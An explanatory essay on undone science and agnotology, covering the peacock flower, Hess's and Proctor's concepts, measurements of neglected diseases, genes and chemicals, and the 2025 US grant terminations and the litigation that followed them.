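# Undone science and agnotology: how the choice of research questions shapes the available evidence

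## What undone science and agnotology mean, and the claim they challenge

Undone science is research that some group considers worth doing but nobody carries out. Agnotology is the study of how ignorance comes about and why it persists. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have worked on the two ideas since the 1990s, largely because anyone who looks up the evidence on a topic finds only what research agendas happened to produce. Every field, funder and laboratory has a research agenda, which is the set of questions it actually pursues.

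The history of a garden shrub illustrates the difficulty. In 1705 the naturalist Maria Sibylla Merian published a book on the insects of Surinam, then a Dutch colony. In it she reported that enslaved women had told her they used the seeds of a plant she called the peacock flower to end their pregnancies, so that their children would not become slaves. Collectors regularly brought seeds and living specimens to Europe, where the plant became a favourite ornamental. *Exotic Abortifacients and Lost Knowledge*, by the historian Londa Schiebinger (2008), notes that Amsterdam's professor of botany had prepared the bibliographical notes for Merian's book and knew its contents well. Yet in 1727 Hermann Boerhaave, professor of botany at Leiden and a leading authority on medicinal substances, recorded that the plant had "no known virtues".

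In *Selective Memory* (2011), an interview with the historian Alistair Sponsel, Schiebinger said that physicians began to test drugs systematically during that century but left out abortifacients (drugs that induce abortion). The medical profession came to consider them dangerous and ineffective. A trial could have shown whether the peacock flower worked and at what risk. Boerhaave's entry described only what European botanists had bothered to find out, but a reader would have taken it for a full description of the plant.

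### What the value-free ideal permits

Many philosophers of science could accept all of this and still deny that it reveals any flaw in how scientists reason. They start from the value-free ideal, which concerns nonepistemic values, meaning moral, political, commercial or personal aims rather than aims that bear on truth, such as accuracy. Heather Douglas gave the usual formulation in 2009, which is that scientists' judgements should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values" when they evaluate and accept results. The philosopher Kevin Elliott notes in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that even most proponents of the ideal let social and ethical values determine which projects scientists take up and how people later apply the findings.

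The permission rests on a division of scientific work into stages. Discovery means proposing an idea. Pursuit means deciding to develop and test it, which takes time and money. Justification is the support that the evidence then gives to the claim. Merian proposed an idea, but European physicians declined to pursue it, so the question of justification never arose. Defenders of the ideal often speak only of discovery and justification, and they count the choice of projects as part of discovery, where values may enter freely.

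Undone science and agnotology challenge the claim that a value-laden choice of questions does not threaten the objectivity of the answers. Stephanie Ruphy holds this view in a 2006 defence of the value-neutrality of science, as does Mauro Dorato in a 2004 essay on epistemic and nonepistemic values. In *How Values in Scientific Discovery and Pursuit Alter Theory Appraisal*, Elliott and McKaughan (2009) cite both philosophers and write that many of their colleagues regard the influence of values on discovery and pursuit as "epistemically uninteresting", meaning roughly that it makes no difference to what anyone is justified in believing.

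The reasoning behind this position is strong. Suppose a government pays for a trial of a malaria drug only because it wants healthy soldiers for a colonial war. If the trial is sound and the treated patients recover more often than the untreated ones, the difference is evidence that the drug works, and that evidence is just as strong as it would be if a disinterested academy had paid. The government's aims explain why the data exist, but they don't affect how well the data support the claim. The position is also attractive in practice because it allows voters, charities and companies to set research priorities without casting doubt on what scientists report.

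Elliott observes that most philosophers of science now reject the value-free ideal, but rejecting it does not refute the narrower claim about agendas. Someone might reject the ideal because they think the moral stakes should affect how much evidence is enough to accept a result, and still think that the choice of questions does no harm. The claim, as reconstructed here, is easiest to defend for a single study and the hypothesis it tested. Boerhaave's entry, however, was a summary of everything known about a plant, and critics such as Elliott and McKaughan have the most to say about summaries of this sort.

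### From a distorted portfolio to an unanswered demand

*Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, Hess's overview of his own work, traces the first discussion of "undone science" to *Science Studies and Activism* (Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2002), a paper he wrote with three others. The four worked in science and technology studies, the field that examines how research and society shape each other. Their purpose was openly political, as they wanted the field to be more useful to groups with little institutional power. Others in the field had mostly studied how scientists establish facts and settle controversies. Woodhouse and his co-authors proposed also studying projects that nobody had begun, and the possible "systematic distortion of a field's (or even a society's) total research portfolio". They suspected that the causes included cultural blinders, the exclusion of affected people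 from science policy, and the momentum of work already under way. They added that often no group has both the money for a topic and an interest in it.

They gave three examples. In chemistry, industry had built its processes around hazardous substances, although a growing number of researchers thought a cleaner chemistry was feasible. Water or ethyl lactate could replace solvents such as toluene, and a redesigned process for making ibuprofen avoided creating formaldehyde and cyanide. In medicine, nobody had adequate data on whether diets high in organic vegetables and whole grains help the body control tumours. Defence researchers assumed that defence means armed forces, which left aside the technology a population would need to resist an aggressor through strikes and non-cooperation, such as communication networks that an invader could not easily shut down.

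The ibuprofen route is good evidence that chemists could have done more of the neglected work, because some of them had done part of it. The diet example is weaker, because it establishes only that data were missing and leaves open whether the research would have been worth its cost. Woodhouse and colleagues conceded that nobody has a formula for the correct balance of research goals, so nobody can prove conclusively that a portfolio is out of balance. But they thought that some mismatches stand out. One was the gap that the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz saw between the research agenda of rich countries and the development priorities of poor ones. Another was in their own field, where, by Wesley Shrum's count, two journals had published 366 articles over ten years, of which three dealt with agriculture in less-developed countries. The count makes the neglect visible, but showing that three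 articles were too few requires a further argument about what matters.

Hess developed the idea in a 2007 book, *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry*. According to *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010), he was concerned with missing knowledge that a social movement could have used against an industrial or political elite. Because elites set the agendas of public and private funders, and research grows steadily more complex and expensive, knowledge tends to rest on the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. Hess called this only a tendency, because funding comes from many sources, elites quarrel among themselves, scientists keep some independence, and a few projects need no outside money. Even a completed project may have little influence, since other scientists may stigmatise the result and think less of whoever produced it.

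The 2010 paper, which Hess co-wrote, supplied what has become the standard definition of undone science: areas of research that remain unfunded, incomplete or generally ignored, but that social movements or civil society organisations often identify as worthy of more research. The 2002 term "distortion" implies an undistorted portfolio to compare with the real one, and nobody can say what that would be. The later definition requires only that a group asks for the work and that the work is not done, both of which a researcher can document. But calling something undone science then only reports a demand, and the group making it may be wrong about the benefits. In his own overview, Hess stays a little closer to the 2002 idea by referring to research that would "potentially have significant public benefit" if somebody funded it.

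People must also notice a gap before they can demand research to fill it. In *Undone Science and Social Movements* (2015), Hess therefore classes undone science as a known unknown rather than an unknown unknown. In the 2022 edition of that review, he adds that the concept shifts attention from how particular facts are made to the research field as a whole and its relations with wider social conflicts.

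Some demands are for research that nobody could finish, which Frickel and his co-authors call undoable science. Their example is testing chlorinated industrial chemicals one at a time. There are tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of these chemicals and their breakdown products, and critics of the practice argued that neither the money nor the methods existed to identify the unsafe ones systematically. More funding for such testing would leave the basic question open, and might even help sustain a regulatory system that depends on that question remaining unanswered.

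### Agnotology and three kinds of ignorance

While Hess and his colleagues began with groups that wanted knowledge and could not get it, the historian Robert Proctor began with companies and armies that had an interest in other people not knowing. In the early 1990s he was studying tobacco and military secrecy, research that fed into his 1995 book *Cancer Wars*, and found no suitable word for his subject. An older term, agnoiology, referred to things that human beings are necessarily ignorant of, whereas Proctor wanted to say that much ignorance has a history and that people helped create it. In 1992 he asked the linguist Iain Boal for a word, and Boal built "agnotology" from the Greek root for knowing and a negating prefix. Workshops in 2003 and 2005 led to the essay collection *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008). The subtitle of Proctor's opening chapter applies the word both to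 the cultural production of ignorance and to the study of it, and writers have used it in both senses.

Proctor distinguishes three kinds of ignorance, though he admits that the divisions are somewhat arbitrary. One is ignorance as a native state, the condition from which everyone starts. Infants are ignorant in this way, and so are physicists about what came before the Big Bang. Scientists like this kind of ignorance because it gives them work to do. In a grant application, they typically list what is known and request money to find out the next thing. In this view, ignorance is a gap that knowledge will fill in time, and nobody is responsible for it.

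Ignorance as selective choice results from looking at one thing and so neglecting another. Proctor acknowledges that sociologists of science had come to see it as trivial to accuse any particular body of research of selectivity, because all inquiry is selective. He also describes a reviewer of one of his grant proposals who held that science was biased "only in the past, but not in the present". He thinks this confidence reflects a picture of science as mowing a lawn, where it makes no difference where the mower starts because the lawn ends up looking much the same. If the picture were right, research agendas would affect only the order in which answers arrive. Proctor replies that research passed over is sometimes lost for good, because documents burn, species die out and the people who held a skill leave no successors.

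His main illustration, the peacock flower, answers the charge of triviality rather well because it can be compared with quinine, a malaria remedy from the bark of a South American tree. Both reached Europeans from colonised territory. Europeans eagerly adopted quinine and made fortunes from it, but they took the peacock flower without the knowledge of its use. The general point that inquiry is selective cannot explain why they adopted one remedy and not the other.

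Schiebinger first rules out the law as an explanation. Europe had no legal consensus on abortion in the eighteenth century, and most centralised statutes against it came in the nineteenth, although Prussia legislated as early as 1794. In her account, obstetricians, trained mainly in surgery, displaced midwives, who had worked with herbs, at least among patients who could pay. Governments also wanted larger populations, and trading companies saw no profit in drugs that reduced them. Her article *Feminist History of Colonial Science* (2004) likewise attributes the failed transfer to cultural, economic and political trends. These trends could have had this effect without anyone intending it, and Proctor thinks it quite possible that nobody ever decided to suppress the knowledge.

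Some of the silence arose because people who had the knowledge did not share it. John Quier, a physician on a Jamaican plantation, set out to study whether smallpox inoculation caused miscarriage, and the enslaved women did not tell him that it did. But secrecy cannot explain the silence about the peacock flower, because Merian had published its use. Schiebinger also met people in the Caribbean in the 2000s who still used herbal abortifacients, and she insists on asking who has forgotten something before calling it forgotten.

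Ignorance as strategic ploy is ignorance or doubt that somebody creates deliberately. Proctor's chief example is the tobacco industry, which worked for decades to keep the harms of smoking an open question, but he also includes secrets. During the Second World War, researchers discovered long magnetic stripes on the seafloor. The stripes were useful for hunting submarines, so the military kept even their existence classified until the 1950s. They later became important evidence for continental drift, and Proctor suggests that the secrecy may have unintentionally delayed geologists' acceptance of the theory by years.

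All three kinds look alike in the scientific literature because each is a missing answer. Telling them apart requires historical research into who could have asked the question and what they did instead.

Proctor considers some gaps in knowledge acceptable. Courts keep jurors ignorant of matters that might prejudice them, and a right to privacy keeps personal information from other people. Few would regret losing the knowledge of how to torture people or make certain biological weapons. His most instructive example is from archaeology, where most journals refuse to publish artefacts without an acceptable record of where they came from, because publication raises an object's price and so encourages looting. Archaeologists who excavate sites layer by layer tend to support the rule. Scholars who decipher ancient scripts are more tolerant of looted pieces, since a translation may depend on having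 every surviving inscription. Both groups know that the rule leads to lost evidence, but they disagree about whether the protection justifies the loss.

### When one group's gap is another's settled matter

Describing that sort of disagreement requires terms for how people regard a gap as well as how it arose. Frickel and colleagues adopt a set of terms from the sociologist Matthias Gross. Nonknowledge, for Gross, is a known unknown that people consider worth pursuing. Negative knowledge, a term he took from Karin Knorr-Cetina and extended, is knowledge that people consider dangerous or not worth pursuing. Nescience is a lack of knowledge that nobody is aware of, which makes genuine surprises possible. Negative knowledge covers two different attitudes. Someone who thinks a topic is dangerous may expect the research to succeed, whereas someone who thinks it is worthless expects little from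 it, so an argument that persuades one may not persuade the other.

People can classify the same topic differently. Frickel and his co-authors give the example of environmental causes of breast cancer. A marginal group of campaigners and their scientific allies see the possible role of pollutants as undone science, a question they want answered. For the dominant research networks, and for most breast cancer advocates, it may count as negative knowledge. Mainstream research concentrates on genes and individual women's lifestyles.

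The evidence about the advocates comes from Sahra Gibbon, who did fieldwork at a prominent British breast cancer research charity from 1999 to 2001 and again in 2005–2006, with more than 45 interviews and five focus groups. Very few of the women she met saw their involvement as a way to influence what scientists studied. They raised money, and several felt it would be wrong to go "stepping on the toes of the scientists". This is convincing evidence that the women deferred to scientists, and a topic can stay off an agenda because its natural advocates leave the agenda to others. There is weaker evidence that the women had considered environmental causes and judged them not worth pursuing, which "negative knowledge" strictly requires. The evidence also comes from a single charity in one country.

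The status of undone science can also change without anyone winning the argument over it. By the time of the 2010 paper, geneticists had begun to study how genes and environment interact, and Frickel and his co-authors thought that support for research on environmental causes might yet come from the mainstream.

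## How to find questions that have gone unstudied

Almost everything is unstudied, and much of it doesn't need study, so a list of unstudied topics would not show which ones have been neglected. Calling a topic a gap requires a standard for what deserved study. The standard can be a measurement of need or promise that does not depend on the research itself. It can come from the aims of a research programme, which often imply work that the programme leaves out. It can also be a demand, like the one from campaigners who wanted research on pollutants and breast cancer.

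### Comparing research with need or promise

Health statisticians measure the burden of a disease in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. A disease's attention ratio is its share of research divided by its share of the burden. If disease A causes 20% of the burden and receives 5% of clinical trials, its ratio is 5/20, or 0.25. If disease B causes 5% of the burden and receives 20% of the trials, its ratio is 4, and it gets sixteen times as many trials per DALY as A.

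Now suppose that A is a disabling condition that seldom kills, while B kills many people late in life. A accounts for many DALYs because patients live with it for decades, and each death from B costs only a few years. If deaths replace DALYs as the measure of burden, the figures might look like this:

| | Share of trials | Share of DALYs | Ratio by DALYs | Share of deaths | Ratio by deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
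| Disease A | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 2% | 2.5 |
| Disease B | 20% | 5% | 4 | 25% | 0.8 |

B is now the more neglected of the two, although no trial has started or stopped. The two measures reflect different views of what makes a disease bad, and neither is mistaken, so the ratio is worth calculating with both.

Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014), in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, compared disease burden with the amount of research on 111 conditions. They took the World Health Organization's DALY estimates for 2002 and 2004 and counted the biomedical articles on each condition in the following year, almost 3.8 million in all. Global burden explained none of the distribution of articles across conditions. They describe the relationship as negative in their abstract, but the confidence interval for all articles together includes zero, so the safer reading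 is that they found no relationship.

The market for treatment was a better predictor. Evans and colleagues estimated it by multiplying each country's DALYs by its income per person and adding up the results. Each additional $10 billion went with 3.6% more articles and 5.2% more randomised trials, though both associations shrank once they controlled for broad categories of disease. Within countries, 10 million more DALYs from a disease went with about 74% more articles by that country's researchers. They conclude that researchers mostly respond to local needs, and that the global mismatch arises because rich countries do most of the research and suffer from different diseases than poor countries do. They had burden figures for only two years, two years apart, so they could not establish that burden caused the research.

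*Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe et al., 2020) calculated attention ratios (share of papers divided by share of disease burden) from papers on 134 diseases. The 34 diseases that weigh more heavily on rich countries, such as colon cancer and Alzheimer's disease, caused 13% of the burden and attracted 34% of the papers, a ratio of about 2.6. The 24 that occur almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria and diarrhoeal diseases, caused 14% of the burden and attracted 4% of the papers, a ratio of about 0.3, or roughly a tenth as many papers per DALY. The group of diseases that burden rich and poor countries about equally, which includes depression, schizophrenia and ischaemic heart disease, also received less attention, with half as many papers per DALY as the diseases of rich countries.

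The newest figures come from *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to help match 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 with 16 broad groups of disease. Cancers received a larger share of research than of the disease burden, while heart disease, respiratory infections and disorders of mothers and newborns received a smaller one. The overall mismatch, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell by about half between 1999 and 2019. This measure is zero when every group's share of research equals its share of the burden.

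The divergence shrank because infectious diseases and other conditions of poorer regions had come to cause a smaller share of the burden, while the distribution of research hardly changed. When Schmallenbach and colleagues repeated the calculation with research shares frozen at their 1999 values, the divergence fell almost exactly as before, but it did not fall at all when they froze the burden instead. They also found no sign that research caught up after a delay of up to ten years.

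Research moved faster than this during the Covid-19 pandemic. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% of disease research in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years, while their share of the disease burden doubled from about 8% to 16%. Schmallenbach and colleagues also found the long decline in the mismatch when they used deaths or prevalence instead of DALYs, so this particular result does not depend on the measure.

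Basic research can't be compared with disease burden, so it has to be judged by its promise. A human gene can show signs of importance even if hardly anyone has studied it. People may almost never carry a broken copy, which suggests that the body needs the gene. Or variants of it may turn up in genome-wide association studies, which scan many people's genomes for differences that go with a disease or trait. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, compared such signs with the number of publications on each gene. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely to show these signs as the least-studied, so attention does follow importance to some degree, but they received thirteen times as much attention. The 16% of genes that had been reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature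 in 2015.

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays*, looked for the stage at which neglected genes drop out of research. Across 148 studies of gene activity, scientists found 18,295 genes whose activity changed in at least one experiment, but named only 161 of them in titles or abstracts. An abstract has room for only a few names, so the stronger evidence is that the 161 were already much better studied than the rest. This held even when Richardson and colleagues picked one gene at random from each title and abstract. Scientists who later cited the 148 studies also concentrated on well-known genes. So the experiments detect neglected genes, but researchers leave them out when they write up the results.

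The same group had earlier checked a list of promising Alzheimer's disease targets from a US National Institutes of Health programme. They found that 44% of the genes on it had never appeared in the title or abstract of any paper on the disease.

Neglect may not fully explain why some genes are rarely studied. According to *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026), these genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, less active, and active in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to investigate by standard methods. They are also under weaker evolutionary constraint, meaning that natural selection removes fewer of the changes to them. This is some reason to think that the average neglected gene matters less than the average famous one. It applies less to the Alzheimer's targets, because each of those has evidence of its own. *A longitudinal analysis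 of function annotations of the human proteome* (2025) also reports that the bias towards well-studied proteins has persisted despite several initiatives to correct it.

In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave toxicologists something close to an official standard for what needs study when it listed thirteen high-production chemicals as a high priority for data on both hazard and exposure. Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, counted how often articles in 78 journals covered individual chemicals from 2000 to 2009. Twenty substances, most of them metals, made up 12% of some 760,000 mentions. Copper alone had 9,573. The thirteen priority chemicals together had 352. The solvent 1,3-dichlorobenzene accounted for 242 of these, and four of the thirteen had none. The EPA's list made hardly any difference, since the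 thirteen averaged about 36 mentions a year before it and 39 afterwards.

The count probably exaggerates the contrast because one instrument can measure several metals in the same sample, and each metal then counts as a mention. Grandjean and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed articles that the database filed under other registry numbers. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a gap this large.

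This concentration has grown since the 1960s. Muir, Getzinger and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Chemicals in Commerce Have Been Analyzed in Environmental Media?*, found that the 100 most-reported substances made up 22% of the year's reports in 1966 and 37% in 2016. They also checked the industrial inventories of the United States, the European Union and China, which mostly exclude pesticides and medicines, and found that scientists had measured only about 5% of the listed chemicals in the environment. Real coverage is probably somewhat better, because about 30% of the entries are mixtures or substances of variable composition, which would seldom match a list of single chemicals.

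PFAS are a large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals to which people all over the world have been exposed. In *Systematic Evidence Map for the Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Universe*, Shirke, Radke and colleagues (2026) gathered the available studies of health effects in humans and other mammals. They had data for 214 of 14,735 chemicals, or about 1.5%. On its own, this figure doesn't show which of the other 14,521 somebody should test, because chemicals are listed for their structure, whether or not many people come into contact with them.

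### Reading a research programme for what it leaves out

Counting works only for topics that are already on a list. Another method is to take a well-funded research programme, describe what it does, and then ask what else it would have to do to achieve its purpose and what it displaces. Woodhouse and his co-authors did this informally when they noticed that defence research had come to mean research for armed forces. Jeff Howard's analysis of chlorine chemistry, in the 2010 paper by Frickel and colleagues, goes further.

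In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US–Canadian advisory body, wanted industry to give up most uses of chlorine. Toxic chlorinated pollutants had long contaminated the Great Lakes region. The two organisations argued that governments should presume all chlorinated chemicals dangerous unless companies proved otherwise. The chemical industry and federal regulators held that each substance needed its own assessment and that the public had to prove harm. Howard interviewed 27 people, including regulators, campaigners and chemists, and read documents from both sides. He describes three pairs of done and undone science.

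Government scientists identified unsafe chlorinated chemicals one at a time, as evidence against each accumulated. A systematic search for all the unsafe ones went undone, though people sometimes assumed that regulation already included one.

Industry systematically developed chlorinated products and markets for them, but left the development of chlorine-free products and processes to others. Few chemists worked on these alternatives, and there was little money. One of Howard's informants at the commission saw no reason why the world could not live without chlorine, and said, "We're kind of, in a way, captives of our past." This informant did not support the phase-out, so the view is fairly good evidence that the alternative campaigners hoped for was realistic.

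Howard applied the same reading to the challengers. Even if industry developed alternatives, somebody would still have to establish which chlorinated chemicals were both irreplaceable and safe. The challengers said so openly and assigned the job to industry, which would have a profit motive and presumably only a few substances to evaluate. Howard thinks that in the dominant programme, by contrast, the undone half of each pair went unnoticed until a challenger named it.

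An ingenious reader could invent a missing counterpart for any research programme, but most would be worthless. Howard's are convincing because organisations with technical knowledge had asked for the research and given reasons. Someone who uses the procedure without the support of such organisations still has to find out whether each candidate study is feasible and who would use it.

The chlorine case is most instructive about feasibility, because it contains both undone and undoable science. Chemists could have developed alternatives with enough staff and money. Nobody could have completed the systematic search for unsafe chemicals, partly because there were so many. The commission also stressed that manufacturing creates by-products whose exact mix nobody can predict or control, so the testers would not have had a complete list to work through.

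A rough calculation often shows that a proposed project is not feasible. By 1980 a US government fisheries laboratory had run 1,587 short-term toxicity tests on 271 chemicals. According to *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (2026), probably no single laboratory could repeat the effort today. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology* (2026) estimates that about 40,000 chemicals are active in US commerce. Testing them all would take nearly 150 such efforts and would measure only short-term harm to fish and aquatic invertebrates.

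Whether a question is undoable depends on the method, however. Shirke and colleagues report that EPA researchers are putting PFAS through rapid, high-throughput toxicity screens, partly so that they can assess the chemicals in groups. If the groups prove reliable, thousands of separate questions could shrink to a manageable number. Greenpeace and the commission had proposed a cruder form of grouping when they asked governments to treat chlorinated chemicals as one class, but they stopped promoting the idea in the mid-1990s. In 2001 an international treaty required countries to phase out twelve persistent pollutants. Supporters of the class approach could cite the fact that all twelve were chlorinated, and opponents could cite the fact that negotiators had selected each on its own record.

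### Asking the people affected

A topic with thousands of papers would look well covered to someone counting them, even if none of them contains what the people concerned need to know. People living near refineries, for instance, wanted data on short bursts of pollution, while official monitoring concentrated on averages.

Medical research can miss a setting in the same way. Emergency fluids had long been promoted as a treatment for children with severe infections, but a trial in Africa found that they increased deaths in the short term. Counting papers by disease would not have revealed the problem. Evans and colleagues quote a Ugandan doctor, Peter Olupot-Olupot, who concluded that "we need to do more research in Africa for Africans." A clinician who works without an intensive care unit is better placed than someone searching a bibliographic database to notice that a question others consider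 settled is still open on the ward.

The answers depend on whom the investigator asks. Supporters of the British breast cancer charity mostly left the research agenda to scientists, but some breast cancer groups in the United States had joined environmental justice campaigners to press for other lines of research. An investigator who visited only the charity might have concluded that patients had no interest in environmental causes. Yet Frickel and colleagues mention a few women at the charity who wanted scientific training so that researchers could not dismiss them. Some supporters may therefore have had questions but lacked the standing to raise them.

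Nobody can ask for research on a hazard they have never suspected, and for those gaps the other two procedures have a better chance.

### Can anyone prove an imbalance?

Nobody can conclusively prove an imbalance in research without a formula for the correct balance. Woodhouse and colleagues conceded this objection when they introduced the concept of undone science, and it applies to all three procedures.

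Even if everyone agreed on whether to measure burden in DALYs or deaths, an attention ratio of 1 would be the right target only under special assumptions about how much each further study improves health. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues warn against expecting research to match burden one to one. For example, many women cannot get the medical solutions that already exist for some maternal complications, and more biomedical research would not help these women. *State of the evidence*, a 2021 survey of clinical trials, mentions two further reasons for uneven attention: highly effective treatments already exist for certain conditions, and breakthroughs are unpredictable. Even Disease A, with its ratio of 0.25, might conceivably deserve fewer trials than it has.

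Woodhouse and his co-authors answer that every scholar chooses topics largely by personal judgement, so critics of a research agenda are in no worse a position than its defenders. That is fair, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that any particular imbalance exists. The evidence on diseases, genes and chemicals supports better answers.

One way to find unstudied questions is to compare a field's research with the priorities its own institutions have set. The EPA named the thirteen chemicals that most needed data, and the Alzheimer's programme identified its own targets. A critic doesn't need a theory of the ideal research portfolio to point out that researchers passed over these topics. Individual scientists never promised to follow either list, but a public funder would find it awkward to call both irrelevant.

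The size of a gap matters too. Anyone defending a tenfold difference in papers per DALY would have to argue that research on the diseases of poor countries is far less useful than research on those of rich countries, or that delivering existing treatments would do nearly all the good. Either could be true of a particular disease, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if one or the other were true of most diseases of poor countries.

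Comparing two years can suggest that research was misallocated even if nobody knows the right allocation. Between 1999 and 2019, burdens shifted considerably while research shares stayed almost the same. If the shares suited the burdens of 1999, they are unlikely to have suited those of 2019 as well. The shares were therefore probably wrong in at least one of those years, unless burden has no bearing on what deserves study or other considerations happened to cancel the change. The comparison does not show which year was wrong, or by how much.

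It also helps to ask what predicts how much attention a subject gets. Stoeger and colleagues could predict the number of papers on a human gene almost perfectly from its measurable properties and the number of papers on related genes in other organisms, such as mice and flies. Genes that were first reported earlier also have more papers today. Important genes may be found earlier because dramatic effects are easier to notice, but the pattern also appears among closely related genes. The first-numbered member of a gene family, such as AKT1, tends to have more papers than the second, such as AKT2. We can't work out from this how many papers AKT2 ought to have, but it is good evidence that the current number depends partly on the order in which people happened to find the genes.

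## How funding, rules and fear leave questions unstudied

The remedy for an unstudied question depends on why it has gone unstudied. A grant would help a team that cannot afford its experiment, but it would do little for a scientist who expects threatening letters if she publishes. A gap also doesn't imply that anyone wanted it, since nobody decided that AKT2 should have fewer papers than AKT1.

The published literature seldom shows why a question went unstudied, so an investigator has to work out when it was dropped. Perhaps nobody proposed a study, or somebody did and no funder would pay for it. The work may have begun and then lost its funding. Sometimes people collect the data and the authorities decline to count them. Evidence of these events is scattered across sources such as rejected applications, termination letters, monitoring protocols and researchers' memories, and more than one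 event may have contributed to the same gap.

### When funders decline to pay

Hess traces undone science to the elites who set funders' agendas, though he allows that the variety of funders, divisions among elites and scientists' partial independence limit the influence of these elites. In his overview, he adds that industry has gained influence over universities, while scientists and regulators have come under more pressure to answer to patients, users and campaigners. He does not assume that this pressure cancels out industry's growing influence.

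The account is hard to test when stated this generally, because research that suits an elite seems to confirm it, and research that doesn't can be attributed to one of the exceptions. To apply the account to a particular gap, an investigator needs to know who controlled the money, whether anyone asked for funding and what answer they got.

Suppose researchers used to submit 100 applications a year on some topic and the funder accepted 20, but now it accepts only 8. If researchers still submit 100, the success rate has fallen from 20% to 8%, and either the funder has become less willing to fund the topic or the applications have got worse. If they now submit 40, the success rate is still 20%, and fewer grants are awarded because researchers submit fewer applications. The funder may still be responsible, since people stop applying for money they don't expect to receive. Interviews with those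 who stopped would help to show why they did.

In an unusually well-documented case, the United States government ended grants it had already awarded. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and not to use federal money to promote what he called gender ideology. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, 2026) found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) terminated 2,291 active research grants in early 2025 and withdrew $2.45 billion. The NIH froze another 1,534 grants between February and August, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026), a news report on the same analysis.

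Some of the money has been restored. *NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026* (2026), by the tracking project Grant Witness, put the funding still lost at about $518 million. Reinstated grants probably explain much of the difference, although the two sources may have counted the money differently.

Other agencies also ended grants, and researchers at the University of California lost grants for projects on climate policy, racial equity in science education and protecting poor and minority communities from wildfire smoke. In September 2026, seventeen NIH-funded researchers began a class action with the ACLU, *Salles v. National Institutes of Health* (2026). They allege that officials used keyword searches to find grants on DEI and gender identity, and also targeted work on vaccine hesitancy and the health effects of climate change. They count over four thousand cancelled projects, more than Oliveira's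 combined total of terminated and frozen grants.

Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* reports that a grant to study how neurons regulate certain immune cells in the retina lost its remaining $490,000. A keyword search might explain the termination, since the grant text mentioned the cells' remarkable "diversity", but the reason is unclear and the case is suggestive at most. A better test would compare grants on the same subject whose summaries used different words. If the grants with flagged words lost funding more often, officials were selecting by vocabulary and not by subject.

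The termination letters are good evidence of a general policy but give very little information about individual decisions. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), a ruling on the California grants, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit noted that three agencies used form letters to tell researchers that their projects no longer matched agency priorities. One of them, the National Endowment for the Humanities, added that it was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda".

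The government gave fuller reasons when it took the case to the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice's petition, *Trump v. Thakur*, argued that agencies have to choose by policy goals because they can fund only a fraction of what researchers propose. The humanities endowment, for instance, supports about 900 of the 5,700 applications it receives each year. The department wrote that new presidents bring new priorities, and that President Biden had favoured grants that advanced equity. The Trump administration considers DEI discriminatory and had concluded that such projects no longer served the public interest.

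The courts have mostly ruled against the government. In June 2025 a federal judge declared hundreds of the NIH terminations "void and illegal", as Waldman (2025) reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*. Two months later the Supreme Court let the NIH stop paying about $783 million of the disputed grants, at least temporarily. The Court left in place the part of the ruling that threw out the NIH's policy memos, according to KAXE's *Supreme Court allows NIH to stop making nearly $800M in research grants* (2025).

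In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that agencies had probably violated the constitutional right to free speech by singling out California grants for the viewpoints they seemed to express. It rejected a separate challenge to the unexplained form letters because that claim probably belonged in a different court. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on 16 November, so the free-speech ruling stands.

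In July 2026, Indira Talwani, a judge in Boston, went further and ruled that a widely used federal regulation does not let agencies end grants over priorities they adopted after making the award (Raymond, 2026, *US judge says Trump administration cannot revoke grants*). The government has appealed, and Talwani has refused to suspend her ruling in the meantime, according to Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*.

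None of these rulings guarantees future funding for the cancelled subjects. On Talwani's reading, agencies only have to tell researchers their priorities before awarding the money. Even the researchers suing the NIH accept that the government may set priorities and choose among competing proposals. An agency that quietly stopped funding new work on a subject could leave the same gap as one that cancelled grants, but it would leave no termination letters for an investigator to find.

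The case supports Hess's claim that whoever controls the money can shape the research agenda, but it complicates his picture of elites. The federal government had supported the cancelled projects, some of them under the previous administration, so division among elites first helped these subjects and later hurt them. The variety of funders, which Hess also sees as a limit on elite control, offered less protection than one might hope. The University of California received over $4 billion in federal research awards in 2024, and the researchers who sued declared that they had no other funding readily available.

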